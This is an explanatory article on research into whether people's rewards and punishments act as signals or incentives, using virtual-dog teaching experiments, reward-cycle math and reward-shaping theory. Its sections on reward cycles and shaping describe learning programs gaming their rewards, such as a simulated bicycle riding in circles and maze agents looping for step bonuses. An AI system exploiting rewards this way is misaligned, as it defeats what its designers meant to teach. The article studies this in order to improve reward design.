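# Do people use rewards to signal or to reinforce? Experiments with virtual dogs and other learners

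## Two ways to understand a reward

Evaluative feedback is a reward or punishment that a teacher gives in response to a learner's action, to try to change what the learner does next. Examples include a treat, a hug, a scolding and an electric shock. The teacher may be a parent, a dog owner or someone at a keyboard, and the learner may be a child, a dog or a computer program. Psychologists have long studied how learners respond to such feedback. There is less research on teachers and how they expect learners to interpret it.

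*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes an owner who wants her dog, Fido, to walk to the house along a path and keep off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit every time he moves toward the house. Suppose the walk takes four steps. If Fido takes each biscuit to mean that he has just made the right move, he will put the right moves together and end up indoors with four biscuits. If he simply wants biscuits, he can get more by pacing. A step back earns him nothing, but it lets him repeat the forward step and get another biscuit. Going forward and back, he has five biscuits after nine moves, and he can get more for as long as the owner keeps giving them. She never rewards him for walking away from the house, but her rewards still give him a reason to do it. She could stop the pacing by giving a biscuit only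 when he gets inside, or by punishing each backward step enough to cancel what he gains from it.

Ho and colleagues set out two hypotheses about teachers like this one. Under *evaluative feedback as reinforcement*, the teacher arranges rewards and punishments so that a learner who tries to maximize total reward will do what the teacher wants. Under *evaluative feedback as communication*, the teacher uses them to signal that an action was right or wrong, and counts on the learner to work out the intended behavior.

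An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), illustrates the difference with a small girl, Eve, who gets a sticker for using the toilet. An onlooker would see the same thing whether her parents meant the sticker as an incentive or as a signal. Parents who mean it as an incentive reason that Eve loves stickers and so will use the toilet again. Parents who mean it as a signal reason that Eve knows they don't hand out stickers for nothing, so she will learn that the toilet is the right place to go.

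A teacher can also use a reward to signal and reinforce at once. Ho and colleagues point out that the signal probably depends partly on the incentive, because if a biscuit were a purely arbitrary sign, owners could just as easily use it to mean "wrong", which is hard to imagine.

The answer matters for programs that learn from people's rewards and punishments, because some of them are designed to maximize total reward. If people use rewards to signal that an action is correct, such a program can collect plenty of reward without ever learning the task.

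### Where the two ideas come from

The reinforcement hypothesis comes from more than a century of research on how animals learn from consequences. At the end of the nineteenth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. B. F. Skinner based operant conditioning on a similar principle, that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a behavior when a reinforcement such as food follows it.

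In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner told readers how to try this at home with a hungry dog, some food and a small noisemaker. The dog first learns that the noise means food, which lets the teacher mark a movement the instant it happens. Skinner warned that even a one-second delay destroys much of the effect. The teacher then sounds the noisemaker when the dog turns toward a low cupboard. Once the dog faces the cupboard most of the time, the teacher rewards it with food only for moving nearer, and after that only for bringing its nose close to the handle. Skinner reckoned that even a beginner would need no more than five minutes.

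In this procedure, the behavior that earns food keeps changing. The dog gets food for turning toward the cupboard at the start but not a minute later, so it can't keep getting food by repeating the early steps. Fido's owner keeps rewarding every step, which is not how Skinner advised people to teach.

In Skinner's account, a reward can also work without conveying a message, and even without a teacher who intends to teach. One of his examples is a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice, and so trains it to shout.

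In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists applied these principles to raising children. According to *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), the program had some successes, such as reinforcing altruism, but lost followers as the field turned to learning by observation and instruction. It is still reasonable to start from the idea that people teach with incentives. Ho's master's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, gives two reasons. People pursue rewards themselves and may assume that others do too. They also already explain other people's behavior by what those people want, so offering a dog something it wants would be a small extension of an everyday skill. Brain imaging offers some support as well, since praise and friendly faces activate areas that also respond to food and money. But this evidence comes from people receiving rewards, so it doesn't show what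 people giving them have in mind.

The communication hypothesis comes from research on how people recognize that someone is trying to tell them something. In 1986, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson called an act *ostensive* if it makes plain that the person doing it intends to convey something. Jacob explains in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)* that later work on teaching starts from this concept. As part of that work, Csibra and Gergely argue in *Natural pedagogy* (2009) that human infants come prepared to be taught. Infants notice signals that someone is addressing them, and they tend to take what follows as generally true.

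An experiment with a classic hiding game supports this. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A while calling a ten-month-old by name and looking back and forth between the child and the container. The adult then hides the toy under container B in full view, and infants typically keep searching under A. When the experimenters left out the calling and the looking, infants made this mistake much less often. They seem to have taken the repeated hiding as a lesson when the adult addressed them, and otherwise as just a series of events.

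*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) cites that experiment and puts the idea into mathematical form for teaching by example. In the model, the teacher picks the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right concept. The learner knows that the teacher picked them to be helpful, and so can conclude more from them than from examples chosen at random.

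Ho illustrates the point with two children and a picture of a zebra. One child finds the picture by chance, while the other gets it from an adult who says the animal is a zebra. The second child has better reason to conclude that stripes distinguish zebras, because a helpful adult would be unlikely to choose a strange striped horse as the example unless the stripes mattered. The communication hypothesis applies the same reasoning to biscuits. The learner assumes the teacher chose to give the biscuit, and asks what the teacher must want if this step earned one.

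A learner who reasons this way should also keep a behavior going after the rewards stop. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading the work, but Allen keeps writing that way. Someone who did it only for the praise would have stopped. The example isn't evidence about real students, but most readers will recognize it. The message in Allen's case differs slightly from the one in Fido's. The mentor's praise shows Allen how valuable a way of writing is, whereas a reward in the 2015 and 2019 papers shows the learner that an action was correct.

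### States, policies and discounting

To compare the hypotheses precisely, Ho and colleagues use terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from rewards how to act. A *state* is the learner's situation, which for Fido is where he is standing. An *action* is a move he can make from there. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, and the *target policy* is the one the teacher wants the learner to acquire. Because a policy covers states off the ideal route too, the target policy includes how Fido should get out of the flowerbeds if he strays into them.

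A *reward* here is a number that measures how good or bad an immediate outcome is. Ho and colleagues represent feedback on a scale from −1 to +1, so praise might be +0.5 and an electric shock −1. An action's *value*, by contrast, includes everything the action can be expected to lead to. In Ho and colleagues' example, eating honey is rewarding, and opening the jar has value only because it leads to the honey. Likewise, Fido gets no biscuit for stepping back down the path, but the step has value because it sets up the next biscuit.

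Its value depends on his patience. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how much a learner values later rewards relative to immediate ones. With γ = 0.9, a biscuit one step away is worth 0.9 of a biscuit now, and a biscuit two steps away is worth 0.81. A learner with γ at or near 0 is *myopic* and considers only the reward from the present step. A myopic Fido would never step back, because stepping back brings no immediate reward.

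*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) explains two ways a learner can seek the largest discounted total reward. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each state. After every move, it compares what it expected with what it got, counting both the immediate reward and the stored value of the new state, and raises or lowers that action's value accordingly. A *model-based* learner keeps a map of where each action leads and what reward each state gives, and searches the map for the best plan.

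Model-based and model-free learners differ most when something changes. If a model-based learner finds out that the usual road home is blocked, it can plan another route at once. A model-free learner has to run into the obstacle, perhaps many times, before its stored values adjust. But it can choose faster, because looking up a stored value takes far less work than searching a map.

Drummond and Niv connect model-free learning with Thorndike's stamped-in habits, and model-based learning with the psychologist Edward Tolman, who argued that animals form mental maps. Rats show both patterns. After long training, rats kept pressing a lever for a food even after experimenters had paired it with illness, while rats with only moderate training pressed less.

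A model-based dog plans ahead using what it knows about the yard and what earns a biscuit, but it plans only to get more biscuits and does not understand its owner. Model-free and model-based dogs are both *reward-maximizing learners*, and the model-based dog is, if anything, better able to discover that pacing back and forth earns more biscuits. An *action-signaling learner* instead treats feedback as evidence about whether an action belongs to the target policy.

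### The Path-Following task

Most laboratory tasks cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose a teacher rewards a rat for pressing a particular lever. A reward-maximizing rat presses it to get more reward, while an action-signaling rat presses it because the reward has marked it as the right one. The two rats behave identically, and the teacher would give the same reward under either hypothesis. Ho and colleagues note that most studies of reward learning have this limitation, since participants only choose among a few "slot machines."

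The hypotheses predict different behavior only when an action also changes which rewards the learner can reach next, and the learner can return to a place where it has already earned a reward. Even then, as Ho and colleagues observed in 2015, the predictions differ only if the learner takes future feedback into account. A myopic learner chooses whichever action gets the best immediate feedback, as an action-signaling learner does.

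The researchers therefore turned Fido's yard into a grid of nine tiles. They called the task Garden-Path in 2015 and Path-Following in 2019.

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | path | path | goal (the house) |
| **Middle row** | path | garden | garden |
| **Bottom row** | start | garden | garden |

The dog starts at the bottom left and moves one tile up, down, left or right at a time. The goal is the house at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are garden. The teacher gives feedback after each move. The correct sequence is up, up, right, right. The first three moves are *intermediate actions*, correct steps that do not complete the task, and the fourth takes the dog into the house and ends the round.

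Six routes get from start to goal in four moves, the fewest possible, and only the path stays out of the garden. Since the path is as short as any route through the flowerbeds, any preference the dog develops between them has to come from the teacher.

The layout also gives the dog many ways to repeat steps on the path. It can pace between two path tiles, as Fido did, or leave the path, cross the garden and rejoin the path near the start. If a teacher rewards each correct step generously, the dog may get more reward than punishment from such a circuit, depending on how severely the teacher punishes the garden steps.

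Ho and colleagues chose a dog as the learner because people know dogs well but are unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking. This makes the test harder for the communication hypothesis, because an action-signaling learner has to reason about what its teacher intends. If people use rewards to communicate even with a dog, they are probably not doing so because they think the learner is unusually clever.

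The participants in these experiments are the teachers, while the formal models describe learners. Ho and colleagues state that neither model describes what goes on in a participant's head. The researchers collect the rewards and punishments that people give, then work out how a reward-maximizing learner and an action-signaling learner would each respond. If the feedback would teach one learner but not the other, that is evidence about which kind of learner people had in mind, or at least which kind their habits suit. It is not evidence about how real dogs learn, because the dogs in the task were animations and the participants knew it.

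## When the same feedback teaches one learner and misleads another

To predict how a learner would respond to a teacher, Ho and colleagues had to specify what each kind of learner does with feedback. In both models, s is the state, a is the action and f is the feedback on that action.

### Adding up rewards

The reward-maximizing learner works out an *action value*, Q, for every move open to it:

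Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + γ³f₃ + …

The first term, f₀, is the feedback for move a. The later terms are the feedback for the moves that follow, each multiplied by another factor of γ. The learner calculates them by assuming that it will make the most rewarding moves it can from then on. In each state it picks the move with the highest Q. The full equation also averages over chance outcomes, which makes no difference in a yard where every move has only one possible result.

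This equation has no term for the teacher. In 2015, Ho and colleagues compared feedback in this view to a ripe apple that falls when someone shakes a branch. The learner wants more apples and has no reason to look for a message in them. The equation applies to both model-free and model-based learners, since both should arrive at the same values with steady feedback and enough experience.

### Treating rewards as evidence

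The action-signaling learner starts from the fact that the teacher has a target policy in mind and the learner doesn't know which. In the nine-tile yard there are eight tiles from which Fido has to move, with two, three or four moves available on each. That makes 2,592 possible policies. The learner gives each one a probability and revises it after every piece of feedback, using Bayes' rule:

P(π | h) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

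Here π is one candidate for the target policy, and h is the history of moves and feedback so far. P(π) is the *prior*, the probability the learner gave that candidate before any feedback. Each further factor is a *likelihood*, which measures how well one piece of feedback fits the idea that the teacher wants π. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner rescales the results to add up to 1.

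For the likelihood, Ho and colleagues use a pair of S-shaped curves called sigmoids:

- if a is the right move under π: 1 / (1 + e^(−βf))
- if a is a wrong move under π: 1 / (1 + e^(βf))

The constant e is about 2.718, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the learner expects a teacher to distinguish right from wrong. With β = 2, praise of +0.5 has a likelihood of 0.73 if the step was right and 0.27 if it was wrong, so it favors "right" by a factor of 2.7. A biscuit (+1) favors "right" by a factor of 7.4, and a shock (−1) favors "wrong" by the same factor. Feedback of zero fits both equally well, so the learner learns nothing from it. Ho and colleagues got similar results in simulations and pilot studies that used straight lines instead of this curve, so its exact shape matters little.

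Suppose Fido stands one tile above the start, where he can go up, down or right, and he considers each equally likely to be correct. He goes up and his owner praises him. The probability he gives to up being correct rises from 33% to 58%, and then to 79% if he is praised for the same move again. When he has to choose, he adds up, for each move, the probabilities of all the policies that include it, and makes the move with the highest total.

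Praising this dog a tenth time for the same step would make him slightly surer of something he already believes, but it would give him no reason to go back and take the step again. The model assumes that he wants to do the right thing once he knows what it is, which is a strong assumption about a dog. Ho and colleagues stated it explicitly in 2015 as part of what a communicating teacher expects of a learner.

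The 2015 model did not use probabilities, and its learner made whichever move got the best immediate feedback. The later Bayesian version can accumulate evidence but also ignores future rewards, so a teacher who assumed dogs were myopic might give the same feedback as one who was signaling.

### Fido does the sums

Suppose Fido's owner praises every correct step (+0.5), scolds every wrong one (−0.5) and gives him a biscuit for entering the house (+1). Stepping from the garden back onto the path counts as a correct step.

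Pacing back and forth on the path earns Fido no net reward under this scheme, since each scolding for a step back cancels the praise for a step forward. He can earn more by looping through the garden. If he goes up, up, right, down, down, left, he takes three correct steps along the path, two wrong ones through the flowerbeds and a correct one back to the start. The four praises and two scoldings total +1.0. A shorter loop, which begins one tile above the start and goes up, right, down, left, earns three praises and one scolding, also a total of +1.0, in only four moves.

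Going home earns three praises and a biscuit, and then the round is over. Whether a loop beats that depends on γ.

| Fido's plan, from the start | Feedback, move by move | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +1 | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| Repeat the six-step loop forever | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5, and again | 2.04 | 0.81 |
| Go up one tile, then repeat the four-step loop forever | +0.5, then +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, and again | 2.88 | 0.87 |

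At γ = 0.9, going home is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 1 = 2.08.

One lap of the six-step loop is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 − 0.3645 − 0.328 + 0.295 = 0.958. Each later lap brings the same feedback six moves later, so it is worth 0.9⁶ times as much as the lap before it. The total value of looping forever is the value of one lap divided by (1 − γ^L), where L is the number of moves in a lap. Here that is 0.958 / 0.469 = 2.04, slightly less than the value of going home.

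One lap of the four-step loop is worth 0.5 + 0.45 − 0.405 + 0.3645 = 0.91. Repeating it forever is worth 0.91 / 0.344 = 2.64 from the tile above the start. Fido needs one move to reach that tile, so from the start the plan is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.64 = 2.88, well above the 2.08 for going home.

Fido's decisive choice comes on the last tile of the path, where the house is one step to the right. Going in has a Q of 1. Going down into the flowerbeds gets him a scolding, but the loop that follows brings its Q to 2.09. A reward-maximizing Fido who has learned these values will always walk up to the house and then turn into the flowerbeds. An action-signaling Fido remembers a biscuit for going right and a scolding for going down, so he goes into the house.

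At γ = 0.5, going home is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.00. One lap of the four-step loop is worth 0.6875 and endless laps are worth 0.6875 / 0.9375 = 0.73, so the looping plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.87 from the start. This less patient Fido therefore goes home, even though his owner gives the same feedback. Fido switches from looping to going home when γ drops below about 0.83. As a rule of thumb, a learner looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) moves, which is ten moves at γ = 0.9 and only two at γ = 0.5.

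In all these calculations, Fido earns nothing more after he reaches the house, which is a standard assumption in models of tasks with a definite finish. The assumption matters because if Fido expected his owner to carry him straight back to the start for another round on the same terms, going home would also be part of a loop. At γ = 0.9 it would be worth about 6.06, far more than any circuit of the flowerbeds.

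### Two definitions and a theorem

Ho and colleagues define a positive reward cycle in two ways, and the example shows why the difference matters.

In the main text of their paper, a positive reward cycle is any sequence of moves that returns the learner to its starting point with a discounted total above zero. Both garden loops meet this definition at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.5. But a positive total doesn't guarantee that Fido will prefer a loop to going home. At γ = 0.5 he still goes home, and even at γ = 0.9 he would rather go home than repeat the six-step loop.

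The definition in the paper's appendix is stricter. The learner must return to its starting state, make at least one move that the target policy forbids, and earn more over the whole period than it would have by following the target policy from the same state. Repeating the four-step loop meets this definition at γ = 0.9. From the tile above the start, the loop is worth 2.64 and going home is worth 1.76. The loop fails at γ = 0.5, where it is worth 0.73 and going home is worth 1.00.

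So a loop with a positive total reward is a warning sign. Whether it would mislead a reward-maximizing learner also depends on how patient the learner is and how much reward it gets for finishing.

The appendix then proves from the strict definition that if a teacher gives feedback by a fixed rule, and that feedback contains a positive reward cycle for a particular reward-maximizing learner, the teacher cannot teach that learner the target policy. By definition, a reward-maximizing learner ends up with the policy that earns the most from every state. If there is a positive reward cycle, the target policy does not earn the most from at least one state, so the learner ends up with a different policy.

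The theorem applies to any layout of the yard and to any learner that eventually finds the most rewarding policy, whether by trial and error or by planning. The result is modest, because the strict definition already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't require the learner to go in a loop. The owner's teaching would also fail if an unpunished shortcut through the flowerbeds earned more than the path. Loops deserve special attention because a teacher can create them just by praising correct steps.

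The theorem has two limits that matter for the experiments. It describes what a learner eventually does, so it leaves open what a dog does in its first few rounds. It also covers only teachers who stick to one rule. Ho and colleagues say the idea extends to feedback that changes over time, but an owner who notices her dog circling and stops praising him is no longer giving the feedback that made circling rewarding.

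### How a teacher can break a cycle

The surest way to prevent the loop is to give smaller rewards for intermediate actions. In the example, at γ = 0.9, the owner only has to cut her praise from 0.5 to below about 0.35. With praise of 0.3, turning away from the door and looping forever is worth 0.67, while going in is worth 1. Ho and colleagues regard this reduction as the key thing to look for in teachers. Once a learner performs the task correctly, it no longer makes moves that would be punished, so an observer can only see changes in the rewards for correct steps.

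The owner could go further and give no praise on the path, only a biscuit at the door and a scolding for entering the garden. This works for a reward-maximizing dog. At γ = 0.9 the biscuit is worth 1 from the last tile, 0.9 from the one before, then 0.81 and 0.73, so stepping toward the house is always the better choice. An action-signaling dog can work out the first move, because the only alternative earns a scolding, and he learns the last move from the biscuit. But on the two middle tiles he gets silence whether he goes forward or back, so he can't tell which to choose.

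Praise of 0.3 is small enough that the first dog can't profit from looping, and the second dog can still learn from it which steps are right. Feedback with a strict positive reward cycle is strong evidence that the teacher wasn't designing incentives for a patient reward-maximizer, but the absence of a cycle would be much weaker evidence that the teacher was, because a teacher who signals with mild praise wouldn't create one either.

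Heavier punishment also works if Fido discounts future rewards enough. If the owner replaces the scolding for entering the garden with a shock (−1), looping from the last tile is worth 0.64 at γ = 0.9, and Fido goes in. At γ = 0.99 he goes back to circling, because three praises outweigh one shock and he is now patient enough to keep collecting them. A dog with no discounting would need a punishment of at least 1.5 to make the loop worthless, which is more than the scale's maximum of 1.

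The other two influences are outside the teacher's control. One is the discount factor, which has to be high enough for later praise to make up for an earlier scolding. The other is whatever the learner likes or dislikes apart from the feedback. Ho and colleagues mention that Fido may dislike unnecessary walking or may want to play in the flowerbeds. Even a slight dislike of walking would make him go home. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of about 0.12 per move, a quarter of the value of one praise, would be enough. Ho and colleagues include such preferences in the learner's total in their appendix, but assume in their experiments that they are negligible.

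### Why a time limit may not help

Limiting each round to a fixed number of moves stops the dog from circling forever, but he can still earn more by going round once before he goes home. With eight moves available and no discounting, Fido can go up, up, right, down, left, up, right, right. He completes the four-step loop and still gets his biscuit, for a total of 3.5, compared with 2.5 for going straight home. At γ = 0.9 the detour is still worth more, 2.36 to 2.08. Ho and colleagues point out that ten moves would leave room for the six-step loop as well. Six moves leave room only for a little pacing on the path, which raises his total if the owner ignores steps back but not if she scolds them.

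This holds only if the learner knows how long the round lasts, a condition Ho and colleagues state briefly. The eight-move plan takes Fido to the last tile twice, and he has to turn away the first time and go in the second. He can't do that with a policy that depends only on which tile he is on. If he had to follow the same rule on every visit, circling for all eight moves would earn him 2.0, less than he would get by going home. A time limit therefore removes this cycle only for a dog that can't keep count of his moves.

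Engineers face the same problem when they reward programs for partial progress. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can favor longer routes and late finishes, even in tasks with a time limit. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate with each step, although it can still change which route the learner prefers. Fido's owner could likewise praise him only on his first visit to each tile.

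### Rewards for progress that leave no profitable loop

Computer scientists encountered positive reward cycles well before psychologists used them to study teachers. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a well-known case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm were training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

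Adding rewards to guide a learner toward a goal is called *reward shaping*. The work that gave Klassen's slides their title is by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and it explains how to do this safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can stand for how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to a new state s′, the learner gets an extra reward of

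F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, this is the change in potential, so the learner gains reward by moving closer and loses the same amount by moving back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best. They also proved that no other added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original rewards, is guaranteed to do the same without further knowledge of the task.

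The reason is a cancellation that Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, set out in a few lines. When the learner adds up its discounted extra rewards, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the learner arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total extra reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

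T is the number of moves. If the last state ends the task, its potential should be zero, which makes the total −Φ(first state) whichever route the learner took.

For Fido, the house could have a potential of 0 and the path tiles, counting back from the door, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2. The garden tile in the middle of the yard could also have −2. With γ = 1, each step along the path earns +0.5, as before, and so does stepping left out of the garden. But stepping down from the last path tile into the garden now earns −1.5. A dog with no discounting needed exactly this punishment, because it cancels the three praises he can collect on the way round.

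With γ = 0.9, the same potentials give one lap of the four-step loop a discounted total of +0.52, so it is a positive reward cycle by the looser definition. Repeating the loop forever from the tile above the start earns Fido 1.5 in extra reward, but going home from there earns him the same 1.5 plus the biscuit. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that single moves in a loop may well earn a positive extra reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Potential-based shaping rules out only the strict kind of cycle.

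The potentials don't change what the other rewards favor. A biscuit at the door favors all six of the shortest routes equally, so the owner would still need a separate punishment for entering the flowerbeds. She also doesn't have to use potentials. Praise of 0.3 worked at γ = 0.9 because the layout of the yard and the dog's patience were both known. Potentials are useful when a designer can't count on knowing such things.

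Bahrpeyma also describes two later results about potential-based rewards. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora showed that, for some common learning methods, these rewards have the same effect as giving the learner better initial guesses about the value of each state. In that sense, they work as hints even for a learner that only tries to maximize reward. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that the potentials can change during training, as long as each reward uses the old potential for the state the learner leaves and the new one for the state it reaches. A teacher who follows this rule can revise her rewards as the learner improves without creating a loop that the learner can repeat to gain reward.

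Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained a program to cross two kinds of nine-by-nine maze, one divided by a wall and the other by a strip of lava, each with a single gap. In one condition, the program got a bonus for every step toward the goal and no penalty for moving away, much as Fido's owner rewards him. It never learned the task in ten runs of three million steps on each kind of maze. When it always took the move it rated highest, it went in loops in nearly every test. When the researchers used the same measure of distance in a potential-based reward, the program learned the wall maze in all ten runs, with a final success rate of 97%. On the lava maze, the potential-based reward did no better than giving no bonus.

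Safe rewards don't guarantee learning. In another condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used potentials based on the shortest open route and limited the program's view to a small area around it. Three of ten runs on the wall maze got stuck in loops and never learned, even though looping was not the best policy. Changing the potentials to penalize standing still did not fix the problem, and its cause remains unknown.

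## Experiments in which people judge single actions

In the simplest version of the Path-Following task, a teacher watches a dog make one move, responds to it and never sees that dog again. Ho and colleagues ran this version first, as Experiment 1a, to record how each person would respond to every possible move in the yard. They could then work out whether the person's rewards and punishments, taken together, contained a positive reward cycle.

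### Twenty-four dogs, one move each

The researchers recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid them a dollar each. They lost one person's data to a technical error, which left 39. They told participants that they would help train a school of 24 dogs to reach the house while staying on the path and out of the garden, and that each dog should end up able to do this by itself. Before starting, participants had to answer several comprehension questions correctly and describe in their own words what the dogs should learn.

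On each trial, a dog standing on a tile turned and walked to a neighboring tile, which took three seconds. The participant then set a slider with five evenly spaced marks: "a mild but uncomfortable shock" (−1), a scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (+0.5) and "a few delicious treats" (+1). The slider started at "doing nothing", and participants could also set it anywhere between the marks. The researchers asked participants to treat a punishment and a reward equally far from the middle as equally strong.

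The yard allows 24 moves, including the two that lead back out of the house. Every participant judged all 24 in random order, and a different-colored dog made each move. No dog started where the previous one had stopped, so that participants would not mistake two moves for one continuous walk.

Using a new dog each time gives the researchers one response to every move from every participant. A single dog wandering around the yard would make some moves often and others never, and its behavior would differ between participants. With all 24 responses, the researchers can add up what a dog would earn on any route.

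The drawback is that no dog in the experiment ever walked a loop. A loop in someone's responses combines feedback to several different dogs, and it would mislead a real learner only if the teacher kept treating one dog the way she treated the 24 separate dogs. People may not do that. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that participants tended to reward a roundabout step from a dog that had previously walked through forbidden tiles, but to punish the same step from a dog that had already been doing as well or better. Similarly, Skinner's dog got food for turning toward the cupboard only at the start of training. Someone who rewards all 24 dogs generously could be treating each one as a beginner.

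Participants may not have followed one fixed rule, even with new dogs. According to Ho's thesis, 46% said they had changed how much they rewarded or punished during the task, and 48% said they had not.

Participants mostly used the slider as a five-point scale. They put 79% of their responses within 0.05 of a mark, compared with about 20% expected from random positions. They also punished about as much as they rewarded, with an average response of −0.03, so any loops did not come from a general reluctance to punish.

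Only 10.5% of responses were close to "doing nothing." This is evidence against a simple incentive scheme in which people reward the dog for entering the house, punish it for entering the garden and ignore everything else. Ten of the 24 moves end on an ordinary path tile, so a teacher following that scheme would have given no response to about 42% of moves.

### Asking people what a dog would prefer

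Adding up slider values requires assuming that a scolding of −0.5 bothers a dog exactly as much as praise of +0.5 pleases it, and assuming a value for the dog's discount factor. To avoid both assumptions, Ho and colleagues asked each participant eight questions after the main task about what dogs like. Each question described one or two punishments followed by one or more rewards. Participants judged whether a dog would prefer that sequence, prefer to receive nothing, or like both equally.

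| Sequence | Total on the slider scale | Dog prefers nothing | No preference | Dog prefers the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scoldings, then 2 praises | 0 | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 scoldings, then 3 praises | +0.5 | 7 | 0 | 32 |
| 2 scoldings, then 4 praises | +1.0 | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 scoldings, then 1 biscuit | 0 | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 1 shock, then 1 biscuit | 0 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 shock, then 2 biscuits | +1.0 | 10 | 2 | 27 |
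| 1 shock, then 2 praises | 0 | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 shock, then 3 praises | +0.5 | 16 | 1 | 22 |

The researchers then checked five loops in each participant's responses. In three of them, the dog steps forward along the path and then straight back. Each of these three loops counted as positive if the participant had rewarded both steps, because two rewards total more than zero however the dog weighs them.

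The other two were the four-step and six-step loops through the garden, where the dog has to accept some punishment. For these, the researchers counted a slider response as a shock, scolding, praise or biscuit if it lay within 0.05 of the mark for that outcome. They then looked up the participant's own answer about the resulting sequence, or about a worse one. For example, someone who thinks a dog would accept two scoldings to get two praises must also think it would accept one scolding to get three praises.

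By this test, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one positive reward cycle. The count doesn't require assigning a numerical value to a scolding or choosing a discount factor, because each participant supplied the exchange rate.

Ho and colleagues describe these participants as producing the cycles "knowingly," which is too strong, because the questions came after the training and were about sequences in isolation from the yard. A participant could correctly judge that a dog would trade two scoldings for four praises without noticing that she had offered that trade. The test also compares a loop with getting nothing, whereas a dog in the yard could do better by going home. It therefore identifies cycles in the looser of the two senses defined earlier, and does not show that a dog would choose to keep looping.

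The answers do help address another worry, that participants thought of dogs as myopic. A dog that turns away from the door and takes the six-step loop gets two scoldings and then four praises. This sequence is in the table, and 35 of 39 people thought a dog would want it. According to the calculation in Ho's thesis, on the slider scale a dog would want it only if its discount factor were above 0.79.

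That threshold assumes that praise and scolding count equally, as they do on the slider scale, but the participants apparently weighted them differently. Two scoldings followed by two praises add up to zero, and any discounting makes the total negative because the praise comes later. Yet 25 people thought a dog would prefer this sequence to nothing, so they must have given a praise more weight than a scolding. If a praise counts twice as much, a discount factor just over 0.6 is enough to make two scoldings and four praises worthwhile. It is also easier to agree that a dog would like the whole sequence than to believe that a dog on the path, about to be scolded, can anticipate the praise.

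Participants gave less favorable answers when the sequence included a shock. Of the 39 participants, 16 thought a dog would accept a shock followed by a biscuit, 16 thought it would refuse, and 7 thought it would have no preference. More people thought a dog would refuse a shock followed by two praises than accept it. Even when three praises followed the shock, 16 thought a dog would rather have nothing.

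The dog receives that last sequence on the four-step loop when the teacher shocks it for entering the garden and praises the other three moves. The slider total is +0.5, but by the judgment of those 16 people, the shock would keep the dog on the path. Slider totals can therefore exaggerate how tempting a loop is when a teacher uses shocks. The count of 36 avoids this problem because it uses each person's own view of shocks.

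Ho's thesis reports that 85% of people thought a dog would find a shock and a biscuit together at least as good as nothing, but the counts in the 2019 article give 59%. The thesis used the 85% figure to argue that the scale was symmetric or tilted toward reward at its extremes. The later counts support only an even split.

### Adding up the slider values

Ho and colleagues had predicted that a simple action-signaling teacher would give the six-step loop a positive total reward. On average, participants' responses to the loop's six moves added up to +1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61. Fido's owner gave a total of +1.0 with praise and scoldings, and a teacher who used only biscuits and shocks would give +2.0.

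This total leaves out discounting and, like the preference test, ignores the option of going home. A further analysis included both. For each participant, the researchers calculated the policy that would earn a dog the most reward, simulated a dog following it, and checked whether the dog returned to a tile it had already visited. Barring ties, a dog that always takes the same action on a given tile will loop forever once it returns to one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the dog returned to an earlier tile for 38 of the 39 participants.

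This result is the most relevant of the three to the theorem about teaching a reward-maximizing learner, because the simulated dog could have gone home but earned more reward by staying out. But a discount factor of 0.99 describes a dog that looks about 100 moves ahead, and the house is only four moves from the start. Ho and colleagues report that the result also held for a number of other discount factors. The simulation also treats the slider values as the actual sizes of the rewards, so the weakness just described applies to its results for teachers who rely on shocks.

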